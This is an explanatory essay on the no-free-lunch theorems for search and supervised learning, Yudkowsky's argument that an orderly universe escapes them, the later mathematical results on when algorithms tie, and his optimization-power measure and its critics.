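# Yudkowsky's reply to the no-free-lunch theorems

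## What do the no-free-lunch theorems say, and how did Yudkowsky answer them?

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no method of searching or learning beats any other on average over all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded in two blog posts in 2008. He accepted the theorems but argued that they don't rule out intelligence in the real universe, because it is an orderly special case.

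The theorems date from the 1990s, when general-purpose search methods were attracting interest. Evolutionary algorithms imitate natural selection, simulated annealing imitates the cooling of a physical system, and people ran both on problems they knew little about. David Wolpert had already begun to prove such theorems about machine learning, with early versions in 1992 and fuller ones in 1996, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) recount in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Wolpert credited the name to the computer scientist David Haussler. He and William Macready extended the idea to search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), where they compared the set of problems on which one algorithm outperforms another with the set on which it does worse. They proved that hill climbing is no better than hill descending at finding a maximum over the set of all problems.

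### The theorem for search

Suppose there is a finite set $X$ of candidate solutions and a finite set $Y$ of possible scores. An objective function is a rule that gives every candidate a score, and one such function is one search problem. There are $|Y|^{|X|}$ of them. A search algorithm takes the candidates it has tested so far, with their scores, and picks an untested one. Each test of a new candidate is one evaluation, and after $m$ evaluations the algorithm has a sequence of $m$ scores, written $d_m^y$. Theorem 1 of the 1997 paper then reads, for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$:

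$$\sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that an algorithm obtains exactly that sequence of scores from the function $f$. The sum of $P$ over all objective functions is the same for both algorithms, whatever the sequence. For a deterministic algorithm, $P$ is 1 if the function yields the sequence and 0 if it does not, so the sum is the number of functions that yield it. Any measure of performance that depends only on the sequence of scores, such as the best score found, must then have the same average over all objective functions for every algorithm. (The notation comes from *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019), which describes $P$ as a performance measure. The original introduces performance only in this last step.)

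The result rests on several conditions. There are finitely many candidates and possible scores, as there are on any digital computer. The search is black-box, meaning that an algorithm can learn about the objective function only by testing candidates one at a time, not by looking at the function's formula or slope. Wolpert and Macready therefore exclude branch and bound, which uses the scores of partial solutions. No algorithm tests the same candidate twice. Many real programs do, and can perform worse than random search as a result, but keeping a record of past tests fixes this. Only the number of evaluations counts, so an algorithm that computes for a year between tests ranks equally with one that picks its next candidate immediately. Finally, the sum gives every objective function equal weight. Yudkowsky attacks this last condition in his reply.

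Three candidates A, B and C, with scores of 0 or 1, are enough to see the theorem at work. They allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 objective functions. Let one algorithm follow a fixed order, A and then B. Let another adapt to what it finds: it tests C first, then A if C scored 1, or B if C scored 0. Two evaluations give these results:

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed order obtains | Adaptive rule obtains |
|---|---|---|
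| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible pairs appears exactly twice in each column, but the algorithms differ on individual functions. If the aim is to find a 1 within two evaluations, only the adaptive rule succeeds when C alone scores 1, and only the fixed order succeeds when A alone does. Over all eight functions, each algorithm succeeds six times.

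A cleverer rule would do no better, whatever the size of the problem. Among the functions that agree with an algorithm's observations so far, each possible score occurs equally often at any untested candidate, so the choice of the next candidate doesn't affect the tally. Every sequence of $m$ scores therefore arises on $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions, which here is $2^{3-2} = 2$. Wolpert and Macready prove the general case by induction on the number of evaluations. They interpret the proof as showing that summing over all functions removes any link between an algorithm's past and future performance.

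Picking candidates at random is itself an algorithm, so on this average no algorithm beats random search, which is a low standard. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report that over all functions with $n$ best candidates among $|X|$, a search without repeats needs an average of $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ evaluations to reach one of them. With a million candidates and a single best one, that is about half a million evaluations.

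### The sister theorem for learning

Wolpert's 1996 theorem concerns supervised learning, where an algorithm receives a fixed set of labelled examples, rather than choosing what to test, and has to predict the labels of other cases. Wolpert counted errors only on cases outside the training examples, since a learner could score well on those examples by memorizing them. Every learning algorithm then has the same expected error, averaged uniformly over all possible ways of labelling the cases. Unlike the theorem for search, this one depends on how mistakes are scored. It holds when a prediction is simply right or wrong, and can fail under other scoring rules.

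Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with breakfast. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts beforehand, from the earlier bowls alone, whether that day's bowl will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Its expected error is one half, the same as for a coin toss. A rule that expects a run of bad oatmeal to continue has the same expected error as a rule that expects the run to end.

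Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept from this that any fixed procedure for making predictions from data must have an inductive bias, but not that all learning algorithms are equally good. An inductive bias is a set of assumptions that lead a procedure to expect some patterns and not others. Yudkowsky also came to the subject through inductive bias.

### What Yudkowsky wrote

The fuller of Yudkowsky's two passages on the theorems is a single paragraph in *Selling Nonapples* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a post about robots published on 13 November. In the post, he criticises AI designs that consist mainly in rejecting some other design. His example is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose "subsumption architecture" builds a robot out of many small reflex modules, with no central model of the world and no central plan. One such robot lifts its leg higher when the leg hits an obstacle, without representing the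 obstacle. Yudkowsky contrasts Brooks with Sebastian Thrun, whose team won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 212 km desert race for driverless cars. Thrun had also written a programming language with built-in probability distributions and used it to program a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines of code.

To call a design asynchronous, non-serial and non-central, Yudkowsky argued, is like planning to sell "nonapples". The label excludes one small region and leaves an enormous one, and the programmer must then supply by hand all the order that the rejected design used to provide. Thrun's language narrows the choices and so saves work. (One commenter replied that, as far as a prize-winning roboticist knew, all the top robot-soccer teams had been using Brooks's approach, and Yudkowsky allowed that his information might need revising. The point about inductive bias does not hang on it.)

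Yudkowsky wrote that stronger assumptions help a learner learn faster in environments that fit them but slow it down in others, so an assumption that helps in one environment must hurt in some other. He called laws of this sort "no-free-lunch" theorems, and said they do not rule out intelligence altogether because "the real universe is a low-entropy special case". His paraphrase of the theorems is fair, if loose. If two algorithms perform equally well on average, one that beats the other somewhere must lose to it somewhere else. But neither theorem is quite about the speed of learning, since one concerns the scores that a search finds and the other concerns the error on unseen cases.

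The other passage is even shorter and slightly earlier. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008) proposes measuring an optimizer by how improbable its result would be by chance, and adds ten numbered "subtleties". The first concerns why physics permits optimization at all. Someone who forces a switch into the right position has to dump entropy somewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, and counts this as a gain only because the switch matters to them and the photon does not. If preferences had no such order, optimizing would be futile. Yudkowsky compares this to the no-free-lunch theorems, which he takes to show that "cognition is impossible in a maxentropy universe". He uses the theorems only for this analogy, and does not state them or argue about them.

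Neither post explains what a low-entropy or a maximum-entropy universe would be in the terms of the theorems. The natural reading is that entropy measures how widely probability is spread over objective functions. It is highest when every function is equally likely, which for the eight functions above means three bits, one for each candidate. In such a world, knowing the scores of A and B doesn't help predict the score of C. Now suppose that scores never fall from A to C, so that only four functions remain (000, 001, 011 and 111), each equally likely. The entropy drops to two bits, and the algorithms no longer tie. A search that begins with C finds a 1 on its first test in three cases out of four, while a search that begins with A does so in one out of four.

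On this reading, Yudkowsky's description of the maximum-entropy case agrees with that of specialists such as Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who hold that the uniform distribution amounts to an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. "Cognition is impossible" goes a little further than the mathematics, since a lucky algorithm in such a world does well on plenty of individual functions, though it cannot improve its chances by observing.

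The objection predates 2008. Droste, Jansen and Wegener had argued ten years earlier that the scenario behind the theorem does not model real optimization, according to the abstract in Martin Sewell's bibliography, *No Free Lunch Theorems*.

### Where the word "irrelevant" comes from

The description of the theorems as "often irrelevant" comes from *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an undated page on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles that Yudkowsky helped to found. People often report his view without the qualifier, as being that the theorems are irrelevant. He did not write that in either of his 2008 posts, which predate the page and do not mention Wolpert or Macready. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, presents the page as Yudkowsky's discussion of why the theorem has "basically nothing to do with AGI" (artificial general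 intelligence). The Effective Altruism Forum explainer *what are the no free lunch theorems* keeps the "often" and limits the verdict to practical AI design.

On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky summarizes the theorems as saying that for every universe in which an action gains you $5, there is another in which the same action loses you $5. He replies that this holds across maximum-entropy universes in general, but we live in a far more ordered one. He offers the $5 picture as a metaphor, and the theorem does not guarantee such exact reversals. Wolpert and Macready give an example in which one algorithm beats another by some margin on one function, but the second never beats the first by that margin on any function. Their averages are still equal because the second algorithm wins by smaller margins on more functions.

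The page also uses the name loosely for quite different results. One example is protein folding. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is, roughly speaking, intractable in the worst case, but living things use proteins that happen to fold reliably. Another is the proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt, though people can still choose programs that do. Unlike Wolpert's theorems, neither result is an average over all problems. They share with those theorems only the broad pattern that something impossible in general may be possible in the cases at hand.

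Yudkowsky then names an exception. He counts the second law of thermodynamics as another theorem of this kind, but one that really does prohibit perpetual motion in our universe. The law applies even though our universe has the low entropy that is supposed to keep the other theorems from applying. Order therefore doesn't exempt us from every result of this type, and we have to check for each one whether the order in our universe breaks a premise of the proof.

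Yudkowsky's reply to Wolpert and Macready's theorem comes down to three claims: the theorem is true; its averaging condition, equal weight on every objective function, fails in our world; therefore it does not limit real optimizers. The proof is not in dispute, and McDermott notes that even researchers who think the theorems unimportant in practice accept it. The claim about the averaging condition is also less contested than one might expect. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving things and denies that the theorems support it as a description of the world. The problem is the inference to the third claim. Wolpert and Macready had already written in 1997 that the mere existence of structure gives no reason to prefer any particular algorithm. Yudkowsky's own conclusions are also weaker than the third claim.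 He wrote in 2008 that the theorems do not prohibit intelligence entirely, and on Arbital that they are often irrelevant.

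## Is it enough that the universe has structure?

All algorithms tie if every objective function gets equal weight, but they can also tie when the weights are unequal. Yudkowsky therefore has to show more than that the weights are unequal in our world. Since 1997, mathematicians have found the exact condition for a tie, and real problems seldom meet it, which supports his reply.

### The exact condition for a tie

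Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when every function in a set has equal weight, all algorithms tie on the set if and only if it is closed under permutation. A set is closed if shuffling any of its functions' scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set. In the earlier example of eight functions on candidates A, B and C, the set 100, 010 and 001 is closed, because shuffling only moves the single 1. The set of functions whose scores never fall from A to C (000, 001, 011 and 111) is not closed, because shuffling 001 can give 100, which is missing.

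Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extended the result to cases where some functions are more probable than others. A function's histogram records how many candidates get each score, so two functions have the same histogram exactly when one is a shuffling of the other. All algorithms tie if and only if functions with the same histogram are equally probable, so functions with a single 1 can be far more common than functions with two without breaking the tie. Wolpert and Macready had already described one family of distributions that meets this condition in 1997, in which every candidate's score is drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is.

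To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that 001 has probability 0.3 and 100 has probability 0.1. One algorithm tests A, B, C in that order and another tests C, B, A. The first obtains the sequence 0, 0, 1 only on the function 001, and the second only on 100, so the first is three times as likely to obtain it. A performance measure that rewards only this sequence therefore gives the first algorithm a higher average score. The measure is odd because it rewards finding the 1 last, but the theorem shows only that some measure will distinguish some algorithms.

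Few sets of functions are closed under permutation. With ten candidates and two possible scores, there are $2^{1024}-1$ non-empty sets of functions, and by Igel and Toussaint's formula only 2,047 of them are closed. The closed sets might still be the ones that matter, since real problems don't come from a set drawn at random. Igel and Toussaint also give a better argument. Suppose that some candidates are neighbours and others are not, and that no function in the set puts a best candidate next to a worst one. For any such function, some rearrangement of its scores would put a best and a worst candidate side by side, so the set is not closed. Small changes to a wing design rarely turn the best wing into the worst, so a set of realistic wing-design problems would not be closed.

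Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions...*, stated the condition in terms of prediction. Algorithms perform equally well if and only if, after any set of observations, every untested candidate has the same chance of each score. For a genetic algorithm, this would mean that two designs with 98% of their genes in common are no likelier to have similar scores than two designs with 2% in common. The condition is close to Yudkowsky's maximum-entropy universe, in which the past gives no information about the future, but it is a little weaker. Observations can still give information about the remaining scores, but they can't favour one untested candidate over another. For example, if the possible score sequences are 100, 010 and 001, a searcher who has found the 1 knows that every other candidate scores 0.

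When neighbours do have similar scores, a simple algorithm can beat random search by a wide margin. Jiang and Chen (2011), in *Free lunches on the discrete Lipschitz class*, studied functions on which neighbouring candidates differ in score by at most a fixed amount. They proved that if this limit is smaller than the full range of scores, all algorithms tie only in the trivial case where every candidate is a neighbour of every other. Many familiar problems belong to this class. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, two tours that differ in only two legs can't differ much in length.

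Jiang and Chen's algorithm looks for low scores. It tests candidates at random until one scores below a threshold, then tests that candidate's neighbours, and continues outwards from any neighbour that is also below the threshold. They proved that, with a suitable threshold, it visits at least as many good candidates on average as random search, and more if it searches locally at all. They then generated 2,050 random functions on a line of a million candidates and ran the algorithm 50 times on each, with a threshold estimated from 100 random tests. It needed about 80,300 evaluations on average to find the minimum, against about 496,900 for random search, and it beat random search by more than 20% on every function.

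### Structure has to be known

Jiang and Chen's algorithm starts with a list of which candidates are neighbours. If someone shuffled the million candidates at random and left the list unchanged, the algorithm would lose its advantage, although the functions would be just as orderly to anyone who knew the shuffle. Wolpert and Macready made the same point about structure in 1997. They took it as certain that no practitioner's problems have a uniform distribution, which is also Yudkowsky's premise, but argued that the practitioner has to know the structure and build it into the algorithm. If the practitioner leaves that knowledge out, the algorithm has no better formal guarantee than it would under a uniform distribution.

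They based the objection on a formula for the performance of any search algorithm. In a slightly simplified version of Wolpert's later notation, the probability that algorithm $a$ achieves performance $\phi$ in $m$ evaluations is

$$P(\phi \mid a, m) = \sum_f P(f)\, D_a(f)$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that the world presents the function $f$, and $D_a(f)$ is the probability that $a$ achieves $\phi$ on $f$. This is an inner product of two lists of numbers. One of them describes only the world and the other only the algorithm, and performance is high when the large entries of one meet the large entries of the other. Performance is thus a match between algorithm and problems, and neither has it alone.

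In a "rising" world, the scores of the three candidates never fall from A to C. In a "falling" world they never rise, which leaves 000, 100, 110 and 111, again equally likely. The table gives the chance of finding a 1 on the first test.

| World | Test A first | Test C first |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Falling | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Even odds of either | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both worlds are equally orderly, with two bits of entropy each. Someone who knows only that the world has this much order has no reason to start with C rather than A.

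Wolpert and Macready generalized the last row of the table to all possible distributions. Let $e_a(f)$ be the expected performance of $a$ on $f$, and average over every distribution $\pi$ with equal weight:

$$\int \sum_f \pi(f)\, e_a(f)\, d\pi = \sum_f e_a(f) \int \pi(f)\, d\pi$$

$$= \frac{1}{|Y|^{|X|}} \sum_f e_a(f)$$

The second line follows by symmetry, because an even-handed average over distributions gives every function the same weight. The result is the uniform average again, which by Theorem 1 is the same for every algorithm. For the purposes of search, then, being evenly uncertain about which structure the world has is equivalent to holding the uniform distribution.

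This is consistent with Igel and Toussaint's result that a distribution picked at random has probability zero of producing a tie. Almost every distribution favours some algorithms over others, but which ones it favours varies, and the advantages cancel over all distributions. So proving that the real distribution favours some algorithms doesn't show which ones. Wolpert repeated the point in 2020, writing that arguments that the real distribution is non-uniform "do not, by themselves, establish anything whatsoever about what search algorithm to use".

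A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that we face one actual distribution, not an average of them. Weighting all distributions equally is as artificial as weighting all functions equally, and we have a great deal of evidence about which world we live in. After seeing a few thousand problems from either the rising world or the falling one, nobody would still consider the two equally likely. This seems right as far as it goes, and Wolpert could accept it. But it changes the argument, which now relies on evidence about which world we live in rather than on the mere existence of order.

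Wolpert also considers learning the distribution from experience, by recording how different algorithms did on past problems and using this to predict how they will do on the next. The theorem for learning then applies. Suppose Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's most of the time. There are as many possible universes in which Jones now starts to win as in which Smith keeps winning. Nearly everyone would still bet on Smith. Whether they are justified in doing so is Hume's problem of induction, which is not specific to search.

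By the formula, an algorithm performs well if it matches the distribution, whether or not anybody knows that it does. Wolpert and Macready call the match "fortuitous" when no knowledge went into it. Knowledge is necessary only for justifying the choice of algorithm in advance. Yudkowsky's modest conclusion, that the theorems don't prohibit intelligence, requires only that optimizers matching our universe exist, so the objection doesn't refute it. A designer needs more, because something has to produce the match.

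Recent work with language models suggests where structure can help an optimizer. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes the structure of a solution and a conventional solver tunes the parameters. The paper acknowledges that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, the method can't be a universal optimizer. It attributes the method's advantage partly to what the model learned in pretraining and to feedback that is richer than a bare score, both of which take the method outside strict black-box search. It predicts an advantage where good solutions resemble the training data and tuning matters, and only a tie where these conditions fail, as they do on some of its test problems. Here the structure is known in the sense that the model acquired it in training. Supplying structure by hand is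 harder. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), on automated algorithm design, notes that algorithms can gain an advantage only once the class of problems is restricted, and that imposing structure in practice is "not straightforward".

### Simple problems can be hard to search

Perhaps the order in our universe is simplicity, a general kind of order that needs no further specification. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. If the world's functions come from short programs, a searcher might only need to expect simple patterns.

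The standard counterexample is the needle-in-a-haystack function, in which one candidate scores 1 and all the others score 0. With 1,024 candidates, a program for such a function needs a fixed instruction plus 10 bits for the needle's position, while a typical function with scores of 0 and 1 needs about 1,024 bits. Yet the set of needle functions is closed under permutation, since shuffling a needle function only moves the needle. If every position is equally likely, each test that returns 0 rules out one candidate and leaves the rest equally likely, so every algorithm needs $(1024+1)/2 = 512.5$ evaluations on average to find the needle.

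Streeter nevertheless proved that under a tight enough limit on description length, search algorithms no longer all perform equally well on average. Suppose the set contains every function with a program of at most $k$ bits. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ such programs. If a simple function in the set, such as one that cycles repeatedly through all the possible scores, has more distinct shufflings than there are short programs, some of those shufflings have no short program and fall outside the set. The set is then not closed under shuffling.

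When a candidate is a string of 256 bits and a score is 8 bits, any limit up to about $9 \times 10^{77}$ bits works, if it is large enough to include the simple function itself. Streeter compares this figure with the estimated $10^{80}$ atoms in the universe. Any objective function that runs as software on a real computer is far below this maximum limit.

The two results are consistent because a needle function has few shufflings, one for each candidate, and all of them are simple. The needle functions therefore form a set that is closed under shuffling, inside a larger set that is not. Algorithms differ on the larger set, but none of the difference comes from the needle functions. Streeter also admits to not having shown that any algorithm beats random search on these sets, or that anyone would care about the performance measures that separate algorithms.

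Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) took up both questions in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. The universal distribution, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, gives a function $f$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. Up to a constant factor, feeding coin flips to a universal computer as its program produces the same distribution. Everitt and colleagues argue that this distribution is a natural choice for someone who assumes only that some unknown program generated the function.

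They first prove that a free lunch exists under this distribution whenever there are enough candidates. The function with its needle at the first candidate has a short program, however many candidates there are, but at least one other needle position requires a program of about $\log_2|X|$ bits. These two functions have the same histogram but different probabilities, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition. A further theorem gives the same result for a measure that people do care about, the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum.

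The free lunch is small, at least in the limit. For any computable algorithm $a$, there is a constant $c_a > 0$ such that the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum is at least $c_a|X|$. The proof uses a program that simulates $a$ on every possible function and outputs one whose maximum is in the last place $a$ looks. This program is only slightly longer than $a$, and its length doesn't grow with the number of candidates. The universal distribution therefore gives that function at least a fixed probability, and $a$ needs $|X|$ evaluations to find its maximum.

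Everitt and colleagues then use the needle functions to extend the result to all strategies, including ones no computer could carry out. The universal distribution gives every needle function at least a fixed fraction $c$ of the probability it would have if needles were the only functions and all were equally likely. The expected search time is then at least $c(|X|+1)/2$ for any strategy. Doubling the number of candidates eventually doubles the search time, as it does for random search, and a clever algorithm can improve on random search by only a constant factor.

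That factor could be enormous, and Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating their result. If the description of the algorithm is 100 bits long, $c_a$ is about $2^{-100}$. With $2^{100}$ candidates, about $10^{30}$, the theorem would then guarantee only that the search takes at least about one evaluation. The bound shows that simplicity alone doesn't make search efficient, but they say it is mainly of theoretical interest, and it doesn't show that search in a simple universe is slow in practice. They also note that methods based on the universal distribution are in a certain sense optimal for prediction. A searcher, unlike a predictor, must also choose between tests that would be informative and tests that might hit the maximum.

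Needles are not the only problem. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2001), in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem: for every function that a search method optimizes efficiently, there are many related functions on which the same method does badly. They construct these by keeping most of the function's scores and putting a new, higher score where the method seldom looks. Jansen (2012), in *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*, gives the numbers. Suppose the candidates are strings of 30 bits, about a billion in all, and the original scores are 0 and 1. If 2 is allowed as an additional score, there are at least $2^{1023}$ functions on which the method has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the best candidate within 1,024 evaluations. These are still a tiny fraction of all the functions with three possible scores. But some of the altered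 functions are hardly more complex than the original, since a single hidden peak adds little more than its 30-bit position to the program that computes the function.

### What "low-entropy" has to mean

In physics, entropy measures roughly how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with its large-scale state. Our universe's entropy is far below its maximum, which is why engines can run and computers can shed their waste heat. Any physical search depends on this, as Yudkowsky's example of the photon illustrates. But low entropy has little to do with $P(f)$. Even in our low-entropy universe, a thief will need 5,000.5 tries on average to open a four-digit combination lock if its owner picked the code at random.

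The entropy of the distribution over objective functions is closer to what the reply requires, but low entropy is not sufficient either. With 1,024 candidates and scores of 0 and 1, the uniform distribution over all functions has 1,024 bits of entropy. The uniform distribution over needle functions has only 10 bits, and every algorithm still ties. With three candidates, the needle functions have about 1.6 bits, less than the two bits of the rising world, where the choice of algorithm matters a lot. A free lunch requires less than maximum entropy, but beyond that the amount of entropy is a poor guide to whether there is one, even when the functions have short programs.

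The reply works only if "low-entropy" means that some candidates are better bets than others given what a searcher has seen, and that the searcher's assumptions favor those candidates. The lock is easier to open for a thief who knows that people like to use birthdays. The structure that helps is a habit of the people who set locks, and it is useless to a thief who doesn't know about it.

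## What does optimization power measure, and do the theorems limit it?

A thief who opens a four-digit lock on the first try has achieved something that blind guessing achieves once in 10,000 tries. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed a way to turn this kind of improbability into a number of bits. It needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure, which gives each outcome a weight. With finitely many outcomes, the measure can be a simple count. Take the outcome achieved, find the share of all outcomes that rank at least as high, and take minus the base-two logarithm:

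$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y : y \succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of possible outcomes, $x$ is the one achieved, and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ is at least as good as $x$. The second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The open lock scores 13.3 bits.

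Yudkowsky used a logarithm because most optimizers produce results far rarer than one in a trillion. Suppose someone wants one particular text of 100 characters, written with 26 letters and a space. There are $27^{100}$ possible texts, so producing the right one scores $100 \times \log_2 27$, or about 475 bits. If any of a million texts would do, the score would fall by only about 20 bits.

### The baseline for blind search

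Neither Yudkowsky nor Wolpert and Macready worked out what the theorems imply for this measure, but the calculation is short. Take a set of problems that is closed under permutation, in which nearly all candidates have different scores. Whatever the algorithm, its $m$ evaluations then amount to $m$ random draws from a large pool of candidates. For a single draw, the share of candidates that are at least as good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of $m$ draws has the smallest share, $M$. This exceeds $t$ only if all $m$ shares do, which has probability $(1-t)^m$. Therefore

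$$E[-\ln M] = \int_0^1 \frac{1-(1-t)^m}{t}\,dt = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$$

The sum is close to $\ln m + 0.577$. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits, so the best result's optimization power averages about $\log_2 m + 0.83$ bits. That is 10.8 bits after 1,000 evaluations and 20.8 bits after a million. Each further bit requires doubling the number of evaluations, and 475 bits would take about $10^{143}$ evaluations.

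Tied scores lower the average number of bits, but the average is still the same for every algorithm. If one candidate in 1,024 scores 1 and the rest score 0, a search measures ten bits when it finds the 1 and zero otherwise. After 64 evaluations, the average is 0.6 bits, compared with 6.8 when there are no ties.

So the theorems limit optimization power wherever their conditions hold. An algorithm can get lucky, but the chance that it beats $\log_2 m$ by $b$ bits or more after $m$ evaluations is at most $2^{-b}$. A search that reaches 31 bits after 1,000 evaluations either got lucky, at odds of less than one in a million, or, far more plausibly, is suited to its problem.

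Wolpert and Macready proposed a similar benchmark in 1997, though not in bits. They averaged over all functions the chance that the best of $m$ tests is still worse than a given score. This average is the fraction of possible scores that are worse, raised to the power $m$, which has the same form as $(1-t)^m$ above. An algorithm that improves no faster than this does no better than it would on a randomly chosen function. They also suggested comparing the algorithm with random search on the actual function as it runs, by counting how many more tests the algorithm needs to beat each new best score. Random search needs about $2^b$ more tests to beat a result worth $b$ bits.

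Bits above the baseline are evidence of a match, but they don't show what the match consists of or where it came from. A thief who guessed the code, a thief who tried the owner's birthday, and the owner who set the code all score 13.3 bits for opening the lock.

### Do preferences have to be orderly too?

Yudkowsky also argued that preferences need to be orderly, as well as the world. Someone with maximally disordered preferences ("maxentropy preferences") in an orderly world would face "pretty much the same dilemma as the reverse", meaning orderly preferences in a maximum-entropy universe.

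His argument is the thermodynamic one about the switch and the photon. In a toy version with two bits, the switch is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second bit, which stands for the surroundings, is certainly 1. Swapping their values makes the switch certainly 1 and the surroundings uncertain. This is a gain for someone who only wants the switch to be 1, but not for someone who wants both bits to be 1 and cares about them equally.

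But disordered preferences are different from indifference. Suppose an agent ranks the four combinations of the two bits at random, knows the ranking, and is uncertain about the starting value of only one bit. At the microscopic level, physical processes never merge two distinct states into one, but they can in principle send the two possible starting states to any two end states. The agent can therefore pick a process that leads to its two favourite combinations. It has even odds of getting the best or the second best, which averages 1.5 bits, compared with 0.85 for a random combination. The second law prevents the agent from guaranteeing the best combination, but not from improving its average result. If both bits are uncertain, however, all four combinations stay equally likely whatever the agent does, even if its preferences are orderly.

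The comparison with the no-free-lunch theorems fits better for an agent that can learn how much it likes an outcome only by trying it. If its preferences are uniformly random, the agent is doing black-box search over all objective functions and can't beat the baseline. An agent that knows its preferences in advance doesn't have this problem. Similarly, the owner of a lock with a random code can open it on the first try because the owner remembers the code and the lock behaves predictably.

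Preferences are harder to remember in a large world. A random ranking of the outcomes of 300 binary variables needs a table with about $10^{90}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the universe. No physical agent could store that table, and an agent that had to discover its preferences one outcome at a time would face the black-box problem again. Limits on memory and search, rather than the second law, therefore make Yudkowsky's conclusion reasonable for large worlds.

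Disordered preferences would also keep others from recognizing an optimizer. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips was not what some mind wanted. He answers that we should attribute a goal only when doing so shortens the total description of events. Describing a random 30-bit target takes 30 bits, which is as many as attributing the goal would save. This rule also prevents anyone from giving every outcome a perfect score by declaring afterwards that it was the goal.

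### Objections to the measure

Measured optimization power depends on how one counts outcomes. If letters are drawn at their usual English frequencies instead of uniformly, a typical 100-character text scores about 405 bits instead of 475. Stuart Armstrong, who criticised the measure in 2012, described an agent that has to print a whole number and wants it to be as small as possible. Printing 0 scores 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and 66 bits if it can handle twenty, though the task is no harder.

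Yudkowsky answers that the measure should describe how probable the outcomes would be without any optimization. A 2023 post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, makes this explicit by replacing the count with a default distribution of what one would expect if the agent did nothing. This is a sensible repair, but someone still has to choose the default, which one commenter on the post called "the entire problem, basically". Armstrong had raised the related difficulty that a world with the optimizer is never quite the same as one without it, so somebody must decide which differences to ignore before comparing their outcomes.

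The definition also ignores how much work the search takes. Exhaustive search always finds the best outcome, so no other method can have more optimization power. Jiang and Chen's algorithm found the lowest score among a million candidates with about a sixth of the evaluations that random search needed. If only one candidate has that score, both searches still have an optimization power of 19.9 bits.

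Yudkowsky accounted for resource use separately, by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, this means dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system. In a follow-up, *economic definition of intelligence*, he admitted that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for ranking minds by how well they do with equal resources.

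Dividing optimization power by the number of evaluations, $m$, works badly even for blind search. A blind searcher has about 0.01 bits per evaluation after 1,000 evaluations and about 0.00002 after a million, so it looks 500 times more intelligent if it stops at 1,000. Subtracting $\log_2 m$ would be better, since it leaves the searcher with 0.83 bits in both cases. Yudkowsky wanted to take resources into account partly so that natural selection, which he estimated had run $10^{44}$ experiments, would not look as intelligent as human engineers. That many blind trials would yield about 147 bits, enough to hit one particular text of 31 characters. Anything natural selection has achieved beyond that needs an explanation other than the number of trials.

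A commenter called Toby pointed out that a problem requiring more bits of optimization is not necessarily harder. For example, two tasks might each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, and in the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, all 0s and all 1s, so solving it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The second counts as fewer because far more strings solve it, yet writing a good song is difficult, while a few lines of code can do the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program for it. If they could only submit random strings to a tester that accepts or rejects them, it would be harder than the second. This is a good answer, and it agrees with Wolpert and Macready that the task is easy for a searcher that already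 has the right structure.

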